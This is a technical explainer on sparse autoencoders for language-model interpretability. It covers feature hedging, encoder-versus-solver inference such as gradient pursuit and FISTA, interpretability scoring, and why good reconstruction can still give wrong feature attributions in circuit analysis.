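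When an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, its atoms can mix features that occur together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this feature hedging. Their paper, *Feature Hedging*, studies it with a single latent and two orthogonal features. In one experiment, the parent feature occurred on 25% of inputs, and the child on a fifth of those. The ideal latent would represent only the parent, but both the encoder row and the atom also included the child, at about a quarter of the parent's weight.

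We can calculate how much of the child direction c mixes into the parent direction p when there is a single unit-length atom d and the penalty is negligible. The exact coefficient for an activation y is d·y, provided it isn't negative, and the squared error is ‖y‖² − (d·y)². The best atom therefore maximises the average of (d·y)², which makes it the leading eigenvector of E[yyᵀ]. In the p and c directions, that matrix has rows (0.25, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05), so the eigenvector is proportional to p + 0.24c, which agrees with the measured value of a quarter.

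The reconstruction loss causes this error, because it is lower when one latent captures a little of both features than when it captures one feature perfectly. The encoder plays no part, since a tied encoder already computes the exact coefficient d·y, and sparse coding with a perfect solver would learn the same mixed atom.

A stronger sparsity penalty sometimes stops a latent from mixing features. When the child was only more likely to occur with the parent, the latent mixed the two at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1. The mixed latent activates on more inputs, which the penalty discourages. The penalty made no difference when one feature implied the other, since the mixed latent was then active on exactly the same inputs. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second one, and a stronger penalty didn't prevent this. Even when the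 features were independent, the decoder bias learned the missing feature with a magnitude of 0.2, equal to its frequency.

With one latent per feature, the SAE learned the merely correlated features correctly. Features that imply one another do not benefit in the same way, because a wide SAE absorbs them. The two faults leave different traces:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity penalty | reconstruction loss |
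| Gets worse in | wider SAEs | narrower SAEs |
| Parent latent's encoder row | includes −c | includes +c |
| Parent latent's atom | p | includes +c |
| Would an exact solver on the same dictionary fix it? | no | no |

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If an old atom had mixed in a feature that now had its own latent, the atom should lose that part. They therefore measured how much the old atoms changed along the directions of the new ones, and subtracted the same measurement for random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents than in larger ones, and it was still above zero at 65,536. In one SAE, a new latent for stylesheet links in web pages removed the largest component from a latent for the more general "rel" attribute, as expected for a child feature and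 its parent.

The random baseline may be too low. Atoms in a language-model SAE probably share some high-variance directions, so ordinary drift during training would align more with real atoms than with random ones. This could explain some of the remaining hedging at large widths, but it doesn't easily explain the steep rise at small widths.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by forcing small groups of latents to reconstruct the activation alone. Those groups are in effect narrow SAEs, so they hedge. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder row and absorption subtracts it, so Chanin and colleagues weighted the losses of the nested groups to make the two effects cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave nearly perfect features. On Gemma-2-2B, setting each group's loss weight to about 0.75 times that of the next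 larger group gave better results than either a standard or a Matryoshka SAE on several benchmarks, though not on all. Chanin and colleagues don't expect one weight per group to balance the two errors for every feature.

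## What happens when a solver replaces the encoder on a language model?

The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers can't compute MCC. Instead, they measure how well a code reconstructs the activation, how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation, how well a classifier works on the codes, and how well a description of a latent predicts when it is active. A solver reconstructs activations clearly better than the encoder does. It also improves text prediction by an amount that depends on the dictionary, but it barely changes classification.

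### Gradient pursuit on finished dictionaries

Google DeepMind published an early test of this kind in April 2024, using SAEs for the neurons of a one-layer language model. Lewis Smith kept the dictionaries, discarded the encoders and computed the codes with gradient pursuit, which picks atoms one at a time and adjusts the coefficients as it goes.

The main measure was loss recovered. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss, and replacing it with a reconstruction usually raises it by less. Loss recovered is the share of the increase caused by the zeros that the reconstruction avoids, so at 100% the model predicts as well as it does with the real activation.

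At the same L0, pursuit generally recovered significantly more of the loss than the SAEs' own encoders. The team saw similar results in larger models and at other places in the network. As a control, Smith ran pursuit on a random dictionary of the same size, which did very badly. The gain therefore depends on the atoms the SAE learned, and not only on having a strong solver with thousands of atoms to choose from.

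Comparing the methods at equal L0 favours pursuit somewhat. L0 counts every nonzero coefficient equally, and an encoder returns many tiny ones that barely improve the reconstruction. Pursuit adds only the atom that currently improves the reconstruction most, so its smallest coefficient is usually much larger. If 10 of an encoder's 40 active latents are negligible, the comparison is in effect between 30 encoder latents and 40 pursuit latents.

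A pursuit can use any number of atoms from a given dictionary, so Smith could also compare dictionaries trained at different sparsities. The best one came from an SAE with an L0 of 99. It beat dictionaries from sparser SAEs even when pursuit used only a few atoms per input. With 20 active latents, for example, a dictionary from an SAE trained at an L0 of about 100 did better than one from an SAE trained at 20. Keeping only the largest coefficients from the original encoder gave a similar result, so the effect doesn't depend on the solver. It also agrees with the earlier finding that training at too low an L0 makes atoms mix correlated features. Smith suggested training SAEs at a higher L0 than seems best for interpretability and reducing it afterwards.

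Smith then compared the coefficients that the encoder and pursuit gave one interpretable latent in an SAE with an L0 of about 40. They were highly correlated where the latent was strongly active but barely correlated where it was weakly active. The team looked at a few latents by hand and found no obvious difference in how interpretable they were. But a plot of one latent can't show whether weak activations are noise or real features that the two methods detect differently. Smith didn't recommend replacing encoders with pursuit without a more detailed study.

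*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also replaces the encoder with a solver, gradient pursuit, to judge encoders. It treats the solver's result for a given dictionary as a practical upper bound on what any encoder could achieve. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but as the paper acknowledges, gradient pursuit is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the best code, so an encoder could in principle beat it.

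### Different latents, or only different coefficients?

A reader of the Google DeepMind post suspected that pursuit mostly relearned the encoder and that its extra accuracy came from small, uninterpretable adjustments to weak activations. To test this, the reader proposed setting every activation below about 3 to zero in both codes and checking whether pursuit was still more accurate.

The team's reply didn't include that test, but it described two comparisons omitted from the post. In one, the encoder chose the latents and an optimiser set only their coefficients. In the other, a learned factor scaled up the encoder's coefficients to undo shrinkage. Gradient pursuit consistently beat both, so it must also choose latents that reconstruct better. The team expected the proposed threshold to make little difference, because pursuit rarely returns small coefficients. It was more suspicious of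 the encoder's weak activations, since a single pass has trouble keeping out cross-talk.

The reply gave no numbers, and it acknowledged that pursuit almost always picks atoms nearly orthogonal to those it has already chosen. This happens because fitting the chosen atoms leaves little of the residual in their directions. If two similar features are active together, pursuit may therefore miss one.

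*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports results for a different kind of SAE, in which each atom has only d nonzero entries, at random positions fixed during training. This saves a lot of memory. The encoder rows are the atoms, and TopK selects the latents. The main tests used layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions and 64 active latents.

On a dictionary with d = 7, Mendoza-Smith compared the encoder with versions of orthogonal matching pursuit that add atoms in blocks. After each block, these versions refit all the chosen coefficients by least squares and recompute the residual. The error is the length of the difference between the activation and its reconstruction, divided by the length of the activation.

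| Method | Relative error | Time compared with the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.570 | 1 |
| Pursuit, all 64 atoms at once | 0.546 | 2.6 |
| Pursuit, 16 at a time | 0.489 | 8.4 |
| Pursuit, 4 at a time | 0.465 | 33 |
| Pursuit, one at a time | 0.458 | 135 |

Choosing all 64 atoms at once is nearly what the encoder does, apart from its learned biases, and the two supports overlap by about 82%. The small gain of 0.024 therefore comes mostly from better coefficients. Choosing the atoms one at a time brings the total gain to 0.112, so roughly a fifth of the improvement comes from refitting and the rest from choosing atoms in sequence. This supports the Google DeepMind team's reply. The split is approximate because the latents that differ between the two supports also affect the error.

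Full pursuit cut the error by 15% to 25% at every sparsity and every d that Mendoza-Smith tested. The gap was about as large for an ordinary dense SAE, whose encoder weights are free, as for Expander SAEs, whose encoder rows can't tilt away from overlapping atoms. The dense SAE's error fell from 0.365 to 0.279. However, these SAEs trained on only 200,000 tokens, and an encoder with more training data might come closer to the solver.

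The solver is slowest on the ordinary SAE. On one GPU, the encoder handled about 2.2 million tokens a second and full pursuit about 200. At those speeds, 400 million tokens would take the encoder three minutes and the pursuit about 22 days. On sparse dictionaries, adding atoms four at a time gives nearly the full gain in a quarter of the time.

### What the gain is worth to the model

Lower reconstruction error matters less if the model's predictions hardly change. Mendoza-Smith also measured loss recovered at layer 12 of two larger models, both with 2,048-dimensional activations, using 64 active latents.

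| Dictionary | Qwen2.5-3B: encoder | Qwen2.5-3B: pursuit | Llama-3.2-1B: encoder | Llama-3.2-1B: pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 atoms, 7 nonzero entries each | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.608 | 0.726 |
| 16,384 atoms, 30 entries | 0.894 | 0.914 | 0.707 | 0.765 |
| 16,384 atoms, 102 entries | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| 240 dense atoms | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.767 | 0.772 |
| 816 dense atoms | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.873 | 0.880 |
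| 16,384 dense atoms | 0.983 | not given | 0.958 | not given |

Pursuit adds at most 0.007 for the dictionaries with 240 and 816 atoms. This fits the theory, because with fewer atoms than dimensions a linear map can in principle separate all the features, so replacing the encoder should gain little. The gains are larger for the 16,384 sparse atoms, which are eight times as many as the dimensions.

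The encoder of the full dense SAE recovers more of the loss than pursuit does on any of the smaller or sparser dictionaries. On Llama, the encoder reaches 0.958, while the best pursuit result is 0.880. Mendoza-Smith doesn't give a pursuit result for the full dense SAE on Qwen or Llama, though this is the case most relevant to everyday use. The encoder already scores so high there that a solver could add at most 0.02 on Qwen and 0.04 on Llama.

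Such small remainders can still matter. These SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of the model adds its output. Loss recovered compares using the reconstruction with setting the stream to zero, which ruins the model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction scores well. Google DeepMind therefore doesn't find the metric very useful for the residual stream. One of its SAEs for GPT-2 XL recovered about 97.5% of the loss, yet using the reconstruction still raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06.

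### Classifying text from the codes

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested the codes on eight text-classification datasets, with tasks such as identifying a person's profession from a short biography or the sentiment of a product review. For each dataset, they trained a simple classifier on a method's codes and measured its accuracy on new texts from the same dataset. They compared DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary and solves for each code, with SAEs and a linear probe on the raw activations. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over the eight datasets and three training runs.

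| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| DL-FISTA codes | 92.38 | 95.79 |
| SAE codes | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| Raw activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |

DL-FISTA comes first on both models, but by small margins. On Pythia it leads by 0.17 points, about as much as the raw probe's result varies between runs (0.16). On Gemma it beats the TopK SAE on all eight datasets (by 0.31 to 2.24 points) and the raw activations on six. Its average lead over the raw activations is again 0.17 points, or about two texts in a thousand. It makes about a fifth fewer errors than the SAE but only 4% fewer than the raw probe.

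The reported uncertainties cover variation between training runs but not the choice of test texts. With 1,000 test texts per dataset, as in the Pythia setup, an accuracy of 96% has a sampling error of about 0.6 points. The error in the difference between two methods is smaller because both classify the same texts, but a lead of 0.17 points could still depend on which texts were chosen.

DL-FISTA's lead over the SAE on Gemma is more solid, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder. DL-FISTA learns different atoms, so its advantage could come from the dictionary, the inference or both. If its codes also had more active latents than the SAE's, that alone would help a classifier, because a denser code keeps more of the activation. The Pythia setup used only 50,000 training tokens, very few for an SAE, which may have favoured DL-FISTA, since it could learn a small dictionary from few samples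 on synthetic data.

The more serious limitation is that the classifier is trained and tested on the same kinds of text. On synthetic data, linear probes did well on familiar combinations of features and failed on new ones, so sparse codes should help most on new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so they couldn't test this on a real model. They do show that FISTA is practical on a language model with 16,384 latents, and that a probe on the raw activations, which takes much less compute, does almost as well on in-distribution data.

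### Could a solver find features that the network does not use?

A solver's codes might reconstruct and classify better and still be the wrong explanation of the model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early SAE study from Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried several classical methods but chose a simple encoder for two reasons. They needed a method that would scale to 8 billion training activations, and they were concerned that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself cannot access. Exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, so a network surely isn't doing it. An SAE encoder has nearly the same form as a layer of neurons in a language model, so it should be about as good as the network at picking features out of superposition.

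The NP-hardness argument is weak because it concerns the worst possible dictionaries, and the Lasso is not NP-hard at all. The comparison with a layer of neurons is a better argument. As shown earlier, cross-talk forces an encoder whose rows are the atoms to use a high threshold, so it misses weak features that the Lasso can find. A neuron in the next layer that reads the activation along one atom is subject to the same cross-talk, so the solver can report a feature that no single neuron of this kind could reliably detect.

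If this is right, encoders and solvers should disagree mostly about weak features, as Google DeepMind observed. But they would also disagree about weak activations if those were just noise, so the observation doesn't show which explanation is correct.

A network can also use a feature without detecting it. Every neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the whole activation, so a weak feature shifts those sums slightly even if no neuron responds to it specifically. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer, where the activations they decomposed go to the output without passing through any more neurons, so a feature can affect the prediction whether or not it could be detected. In a deeper network, several layers could also remove cross-talk step by step, as LISTA does, though none of these studies tests whether language models do this.

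O'Neill and colleagues argue that a simple encoder is too restrictive because a transformer activation results from many rounds of computation, and they recommend encoders that match this complexity. But their argument concerns how the activation was computed, whereas the worry is about how later layers read it. A network may need ten layers to detect that a sentence is sarcastic, and the eleventh may still read the result with a single inner product.

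Google DeepMind took the worry seriously but thought its own method was much less vulnerable, because the dictionary still came from an SAE. That makes the dictionary less likely to contain atoms the network never uses. It doesn't make the codes reliable, since a solver can still activate a good atom on an input where the network can't read it.

An encoder that misidentifies the features in an activation can still correctly predict how the next layer responds. In the four-atom dictionary, suppose feature 1 is present alone with strength 1, and a neuron in the next layer detects feature 2 with weights equal to d2 and a bias of −0.5. Since d1 and d2 have an inner product of 0.8, the neuron returns 0.3, although feature 2 is absent. The Lasso correctly leaves d2 out. A one-pass encoder with the same weights and bias as the neuron includes d2, and so correctly predicts the neuron's response.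 Which code is better therefore depends on whether the goal is to identify the features that are present or those the next layer responds to.

In the 2024 discussion, the Google DeepMind team called the theoretical argument against solvers fairly reasonable but had seen no real evidence for or against it. The team added that iterative methods do much better on almost every other sparse problem, and thought training dictionaries with gradient pursuit was worth exploring.

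### The GPT-2 comparison

If stronger inference produced artificial features, the resulting latents might be harder to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues tested this on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. They trained three models with 16,896 latents each on 406 million tokens: an ordinary ReLU SAE, an SAE with a hidden layer of 8,448 units in its encoder, and the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), an iterative method, with 100 steps per batch.

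GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each latent, based on the ten tokens that activated the latent most strongly and the output tokens that its atom promotes or suppresses most. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict which of several new examples would activate the latent. The latent's score is the F1 score of these predictions, where 1 is perfect, and it measures how well the explanation fits. The evaluation covered 500 randomly chosen latents for each method.

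| | SAE | Encoder with a hidden layer | LCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median F1 | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |
| Normalised squared error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| L0 | 36 | 31 | 19 |
| Dead latents | 11% | 22% | none |

(LCA's coefficients never reach exactly zero, so its L0 counts those above 0.00001.)

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't require a simple encoder. Their hidden-layer model supports this, because it had the best interpretability scores and the lowest error, but its encoder is still amortised. LCA is the only method that optimises each code separately, and its latents were no more interpretable than the SAE's, so the study gives no sign that using a solver helps or harms interpretability.

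O'Neill and colleagues attribute LCA's lower score to poor training and say they hadn't optimised it for an experiment of this size. They can't explain why the hidden-layer encoder did so much better than the SAE. The three models also differ in sparsity (L0).

A scorer that answered "yes" to every example would get an F1 of 0.67 if half the examples were active, so a median of 0.6 is poor. The paper also reports a statistic of 1,856 from a Kruskal–Wallis test (a rank-based test for differences between groups). With 1,500 scores, that statistic can't exceed 1,499, so either the test used several scores per latent or the number is wrong. This probably doesn't change the ranking, because the gap between 0.6 and 0.83 is large.

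### What an interpretability score leaves out

Explanations and scores like these are based mainly on the strongest activations. In the Google DeepMind test, the encoder and pursuit gave largely the same results on strong activations but differed on weak ones. A score based on the top examples therefore provides little information about the cases where a solver and an encoder differ. O'Neill and colleagues suggest sampling examples from the whole range of activations.

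Even a perfect score would only show that someone can describe when a latent is active. Bricken and colleagues also required that, in a good decomposition, changing a latent affects later layers in a way that makes sense and fits the description, and that the latents together explain a significant part of what the layer does. Loss recovered addresses the second requirement, but it depends only on the reconstruction. The example of three atoms in the plane showed that very different codes can produce the same activation, so they would all give the same loss.

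A latent can be easy to describe even if the network doesn't use it. The activation for a word contains a lot of information about the text, some of which later layers may ignore. An encoder with 8,448 hidden units is a capable classifier, and it could pick out a clean category, such as "the word *of* in legal documents", that no neuron in GPT-2 responds to. O'Neill and colleagues mention a related result from vision models, where K-means clustering beat SAEs on interpretability scores. Clusters can be easy to describe, but K-means assigns each activation to exactly one, so it can't identify several features that are present together.

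Conversely, a latent with a low score may stand for something the network relies on but people have no good word for. To find out whether the network uses a latent, researchers have to change its coefficient while the model runs and see whether the output changes as the description predicts.

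## Why can feature attribution be wrong when reconstruction is good?

Changing one latent at a time and rerunning the model is slow because a single prompt can involve many latents. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that 10,700 to 31,100 latents per example have different coefficients on a prompt and a corrupted copy of it. Feature attribution estimates all their effects at once from the coefficients and a gradient. Any error in the coefficients carries over into the estimate, and the coefficients can be wrong even when the reconstruction is perfect.

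### Dividing an output among the latents

Choose one number m that the model computes. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use the example of verb agreement, where m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is" after a phrase such as "The teacher". Let g be the gradient of m with respect to the activation y, which gives the rate at which m changes as each entry of y changes. The attribution of m to latent i is then

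Aᵢ = hᵢ(dᵢ·g)

This is the coefficient times the inner product of the atom with the gradient, and it approximates how much m would fall if we set the coefficient to zero. To compare two inputs, Marks and colleagues replace hᵢ with the difference between the latent's coefficients on those inputs. Two forward passes and one backward pass then give estimates for all the latents.

The formula is exact only if m changes linearly with the activation. Marks and colleagues found its estimates accurate for most latents but too low in the earliest layers, where averaging the gradient over ten intermediate points worked better. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), changing a coefficient must also correspond to a meaningful change in the original activation. A wrong code can violate this condition even when the linear approximation is exact.

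Feature attribution depends on the gradient as much as on the coefficient. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that the attribution of an ablation (setting a latent to zero) is the sum of a term based on the latent's mean activation and a covariance that can be positive or negative. A latent can therefore be very active on a task and still have little effect on the answer.

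Adding up the attributions gives

Σ hᵢ(dᵢ·g) = (Dh)·g = (ŷ − b)·g

The individual coefficients no longer appear on the right-hand side, so two codes with the same reconstruction have the same total attribution, but each latent's share depends on its own coefficient.

### The same reconstruction with different attributions

In the four-atom dictionary, the activation (1, 0, 0.5) has the true code (1, 0, 0, 0.5). The code (0, 0.625, 0.625, 0.5) also reconstructs it perfectly, because 0.625 d2 + 0.625 d3 = d1. We call this the substitute code because it replaces feature 1 with features 2 and 3, which are absent.

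If an output has gradient (1, 1, 0), the gradient's inner products with the four atoms are 1, 1.4, 0.2 and 0. Under the true code, the whole effect of 1 is attributed to latent 1. Under the substitute code, latent 2 gets 0.625 × 1.4 = 0.875 and latent 3 gets 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.125. The total is again 1, but it is attributed to entirely different features.

With the gradient (0, 1, 0), every attribution under the true code is zero. Under the substitute code, latent 2 gets 0.375 and latent 3 gets −0.375. A researcher would see two latents with opposing effects, although neither feature is present. Multiplying the gradient by ten would make both false effects ten times larger, but their total would still be zero.

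The substitute code would not be the Lasso solution, because its coefficients sum to 1.75, compared with 1.5 for the true code. But a solver that stops early can return a similar code. After ten steps from zero, ISTA's code was (0.45, 0.27, 0.27, 0.40). This code accounts for 98.1% of the activation's squared length, compared with 98.4% for the exact Lasso code. With the gradient (1, 1, 0), nearly half of the attribution in ISTA's code goes to the two absent features.

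*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves a more general result. For any k of at least 2, there is a dictionary such that, for every continuous encoder with at most k active latents, another encoder reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. The proof puts two pairs of atoms in the same plane, so that either pair can produce every point in it using coefficients of either sign. It also confines all the atoms to a k-dimensional subspace, which no useful language-model dictionary would do. The theorem therefore shows that good reconstruction does not, in general, determine which latents are active, but it does not show how often trained dictionaries have this problem.

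### When good reconstruction does guarantee a good code

Suppose that h and h′ each have at most k nonzero coefficients. Their difference then has at most 2k. If the dictionary has the restricted isometry property of order 2k with constant δ, it can't shrink the squared length of that difference by more than a factor of 1 − δ. Therefore

‖h − h′‖ ≤ ‖Dh − Dh′‖ / √(1 − δ)

If h′ is the true code and reproduces the activation exactly, the right-hand side is the reconstruction error of h divided by √(1 − δ). If both codes only reconstruct the activation to within ε, their reconstructions can be 2ε apart and the bound doubles. Mendoza-Smith proves a similar bound for Expander SAEs, using sums of absolute values instead of lengths.

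The code bound also limits the error in attribution. Let ε be the distance between the two reconstructions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute differences in attribution, summed over all latents, are at most

ε‖g‖√((1 + δ)/(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.41, the value that guarantees Lasso recovery, the square root is about 1.5, so a nearly perfect reconstruction from a sparse code implies nearly correct attribution.

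Ordinary reconstruction is less accurate than that. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, reports that a public SAE for Pythia-70M leaves 12.5% of the variance unexplained. The square root of 0.125 is about 0.35, so the typical reconstruction error is about 35% of the activation's typical distance from its mean. Even with δ = 0.41, the bound then allows a code error of up to 46% of that distance.

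The guarantee weakens as the number of active latents, k, grows. For 2k atoms in random directions in M dimensions, the code error is typically at most 1/(1 − √(2k/M)) times the reconstruction error. When M is 512, this factor is 1.3 for k = 16, 2 for k = 64 and 3.4 for k = 128. When 2k exceeds M, some set of 2k atoms is linearly dependent, so no δ below 1 exists.

Similar atoms also weaken the bound, because δ is at least as large as the coherence. The earlier TopK SAE for Pythia-70M had two atoms with an inner product of about 0.99, so for codes that use both, the bound allows a code error ten times the reconstruction error. The bound may be tighter for other codes. For this reason, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* requires the isometry property only for combinations of latents that occur in the data. If those combinations are varied enough and reconstruction error is low, two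 SAEs that meet this condition must learn nearly the same atoms and codes, apart from order and sign.

The paper measures a dictionary's deviation from this condition by the mean squared difference between the eigenvalues of D_SᵀD_S and 1, where S is a set of latents likely to interact. For TopK SAEs with 40 active latents on Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions, the value was 0.183. Eighty random directions would give about 0.10, so the trained atoms overlap more than random ones would. Adding a training penalty on this measure reduced it to 0.114. But a low average doesn't guarantee a good bound, because the bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue.

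### Why the usual checks miss the error

Explained variance compares the activation with its reconstruction, so the true code and the substitute code both score 100%. An SAE with worse features can even score higher. *Sparse but Wrong* compares a trained SAE with one that has the correct features built in. When both are allowed fewer active latents than the data have active features, the trained SAE reconstructs better by mixing features together, so choosing by reconstruction would reject the correct SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs can explain most of the variance while learning almost none of the true features.

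Real models also have massive activations, which are a few entries of the activation that are far larger than the rest. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these entries can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Many combinations of atoms can rebuild that direction, and the combination differs between training runs. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. One dictionary explained 99.96% of the variance but left a third of the variance outside that direction unexplained. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction, the share of the top 50 latents that two runs had in common rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

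Loss recovered can't distinguish the two codes either. Under the definition in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), any perfect reconstruction scores 100%, so both codes would.

Feature circuits, which are graphs of the latents that contribute to an output, account for imperfect reconstruction. Marks and colleagues write the activation as the weighted atoms plus the bias plus an error term ε = y − ŷ, and they treat the error as a node of the graph with its own attribution, ε·g. The errors in their SAEs made up 1% to 15% of the variance, so leaving them out would have hidden part of the computation.

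The error term makes the attributions sum to the correct total for any code. The table shows this for the gradient (1, 1, 0). In the table, latent 4 always gets an attribution of zero.

| Code | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Error term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exact Lasso code, λ = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Simple ReLU encoder | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.14 | −1.02 | 1 |
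| Substitute code | 0 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |

The simple encoder's large negative error term is a useful warning that its reconstruction overshoots. But an error term doesn't show whether a code has the right support. The Lasso code does and still has an error term, while the substitute code has none. Marks and colleagues noticed that circuits from better SAEs tended to have less of the effect in error nodes, and suggested that this share could become a measure of SAE quality. It would measure what the reconstruction leaves out, so the substitute code would get a perfect score despite its wrong support.

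They also test whole circuits. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when every node outside the circuit is set to its average value. Completeness is measured by how much performance remains when the circuit's own nodes are set to their averages instead. On verb agreement in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed for half. This is good evidence that latents describe the model's behaviour compactly. But under the substitute code, a circuit of latents 2 and 3 would also be perfectly faithful, and removing those two latents would remove the effect.

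In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build similar graphs with transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one activation. After they add the errors back, their replacement model exactly matches the original's activations and outputs on the prompt under study. They point out that neither this match nor even zero reconstruction error on the training data would show that the two models use the same mechanisms. Their completeness score (0.80 for one example graph from an 18-layer model) measures how much influence comes from features rather than from error nodes, so it can't detect effects assigned to the wrong feature.

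### Does a wrong code always mean a wrong attribution?

The substitute code supports the main point of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, that good reconstruction alone doesn't guarantee correct attributions. But their claim that wrong codes make the attribution wrong "regardless of reconstruction fidelity" is too strong as a general rule. An error in a coefficient is multiplied by dᵢ·g in the attribution, so errors in latents whose atoms are orthogonal to the gradient have no effect. An encoder that halved every coefficient would halve all the attributions but keep their proportions. And when codes are sparse and the active atoms are well separated, good reconstruction limits the error.

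The claim is too weak in another way, because a correct code for a wrong dictionary can also mislead. In the absorption example, only one of the two atoms is active on the word "short". That atom mixes "starts with S" with "short", and its coefficient is 1.41. If the output depends only on the "starts with S" direction, the "short" latent still gets the entire attribution, 1.41 × 0.71 = 1. The reconstruction is perfect, the code is the only possible one for these two atoms, and the isometry bound holds with δ = 0.71. The bound compares codes that share a dictionary, so it can't reveal a bad atom.

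On synthetic data, a code can be judged against the true code, and the very low support precision reported earlier means that most active latents there would get credit they don't deserve. No such standard exists for a language model, so the exact Lasso code h* has to serve instead. Its advantage, according to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, is that one can say precisely which problem it solves. But h* depends on the dictionary and on λ, and the Lasso can itself choose the wrong feature. For example, when features 2 and 3 are both present with strength 1, it selects only d1. If the encoder's code differs from h*, the encoder failed to solve the Lasso, but showing whether it also misdescribed the network requires experiments on the model.

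### Checks that could detect the error

One check is to compute codes for the same activation and dictionary with both the encoder and a solver, and compare the resulting attributions. Comparing attributions is better than comparing codes because it ignores differences that don't affect the output. For the activation (1, 0, 0.5), the Lasso gives latent 1 an attribution of 0.9, which shows that the substitute code is wrong.

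If the attributions differ, the next step is to calculate the smallest eigenvalue of D_SᵀD_S, where S is the set of latents active in either code. For two codes with 50 active latents each, this matrix is at most 100 by 100. If the eigenvalue is near zero, the dictionary can't reliably separate the two codes on this input. A larger value means that codes this different must also give different reconstructions, so the reconstruction errors are informative. In the example, S contains all four atoms and the smallest eigenvalue is zero.

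A broader test compares SAEs from different training runs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* compared pairs of TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M. The matched atoms had an average cosine of 0.81, but the two codes for an activation shared only about 23 of their 40 active latents. Replacing the encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit reduced the overlap to about 21. In one of the paper's synthetic tests, with SAEs that allow negative coefficients, the solver raised the overlap from 0.49 to 0.91 (where 1 means identical supports). So the encoder seems to cause much of the disagreement on that synthetic data, but replacing it doesn't fix the disagreement on the language model. Even if the runs agreed, their codes could be wrong, because absorption lowers the loss and can appear in every run.

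Ablating latents is the most common check, but it tests less than people often assume. Under the substitute code, setting latent 2 to zero lowers a linear output by exactly 0.875, as the attribution predicts. This confirms the effect of removing 0.625 d2 from the activation, but it doesn't show that feature 2 was there. Ameisen and colleagues note that experiments on direct effects in their graphs are nearly guaranteed to agree with the graph, so the useful tests measure effects further downstream. They also often had to push latents to negative values, because setting them to zero changed the output too little.

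Editing the input is more revealing. Removing the text that produces feature 1 switches off both latents 2 and 3, and strengthening feature 1 increases both activations by the same factor. If two latents' activations always change together and their atoms add up to a multiple of a third atom, the two latents probably represent one feature. A researcher could also check whether the text contains the concepts in the latents' labels.

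Some ablations do test the labels. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a person's profession from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A human then picked out the latents that seemed to concern gender, and the researchers removed them. On balanced data, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while accuracy on gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. This would be unlikely to have worked if the labels had been badly wrong. But the test removed the gender latents as a group, so it would have succeeded even if the attributions had been divided wrongly among them.

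Group totals are also more reliable in the four-atom example, where latents 1, 2 and 3 have a total attribution of 1 under both the true code and the substitute code. Summing the attributions of overlapping latents therefore gives a less detailed explanation that is more likely to be right, as long as the group includes every atom that could substitute for the others.

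## How does the encoder affect attribution between layers?

The encoder affects the attribution of a model's output to latents only through the coefficients it returns. Attribution between layers also depends directly on the encoder's weights, because researchers measure each effect on a later latent along that latent's encoder row. Two SAEs with the same atoms and the same codes on a prompt can therefore yield different attributions for those codes.

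### Edges in an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the latents active on one prompt influence each other and the output. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the likely output tokens. The edge from an earlier latent i to a later latent j has the weight

hᵢ (wⱼ · J dᵢ)

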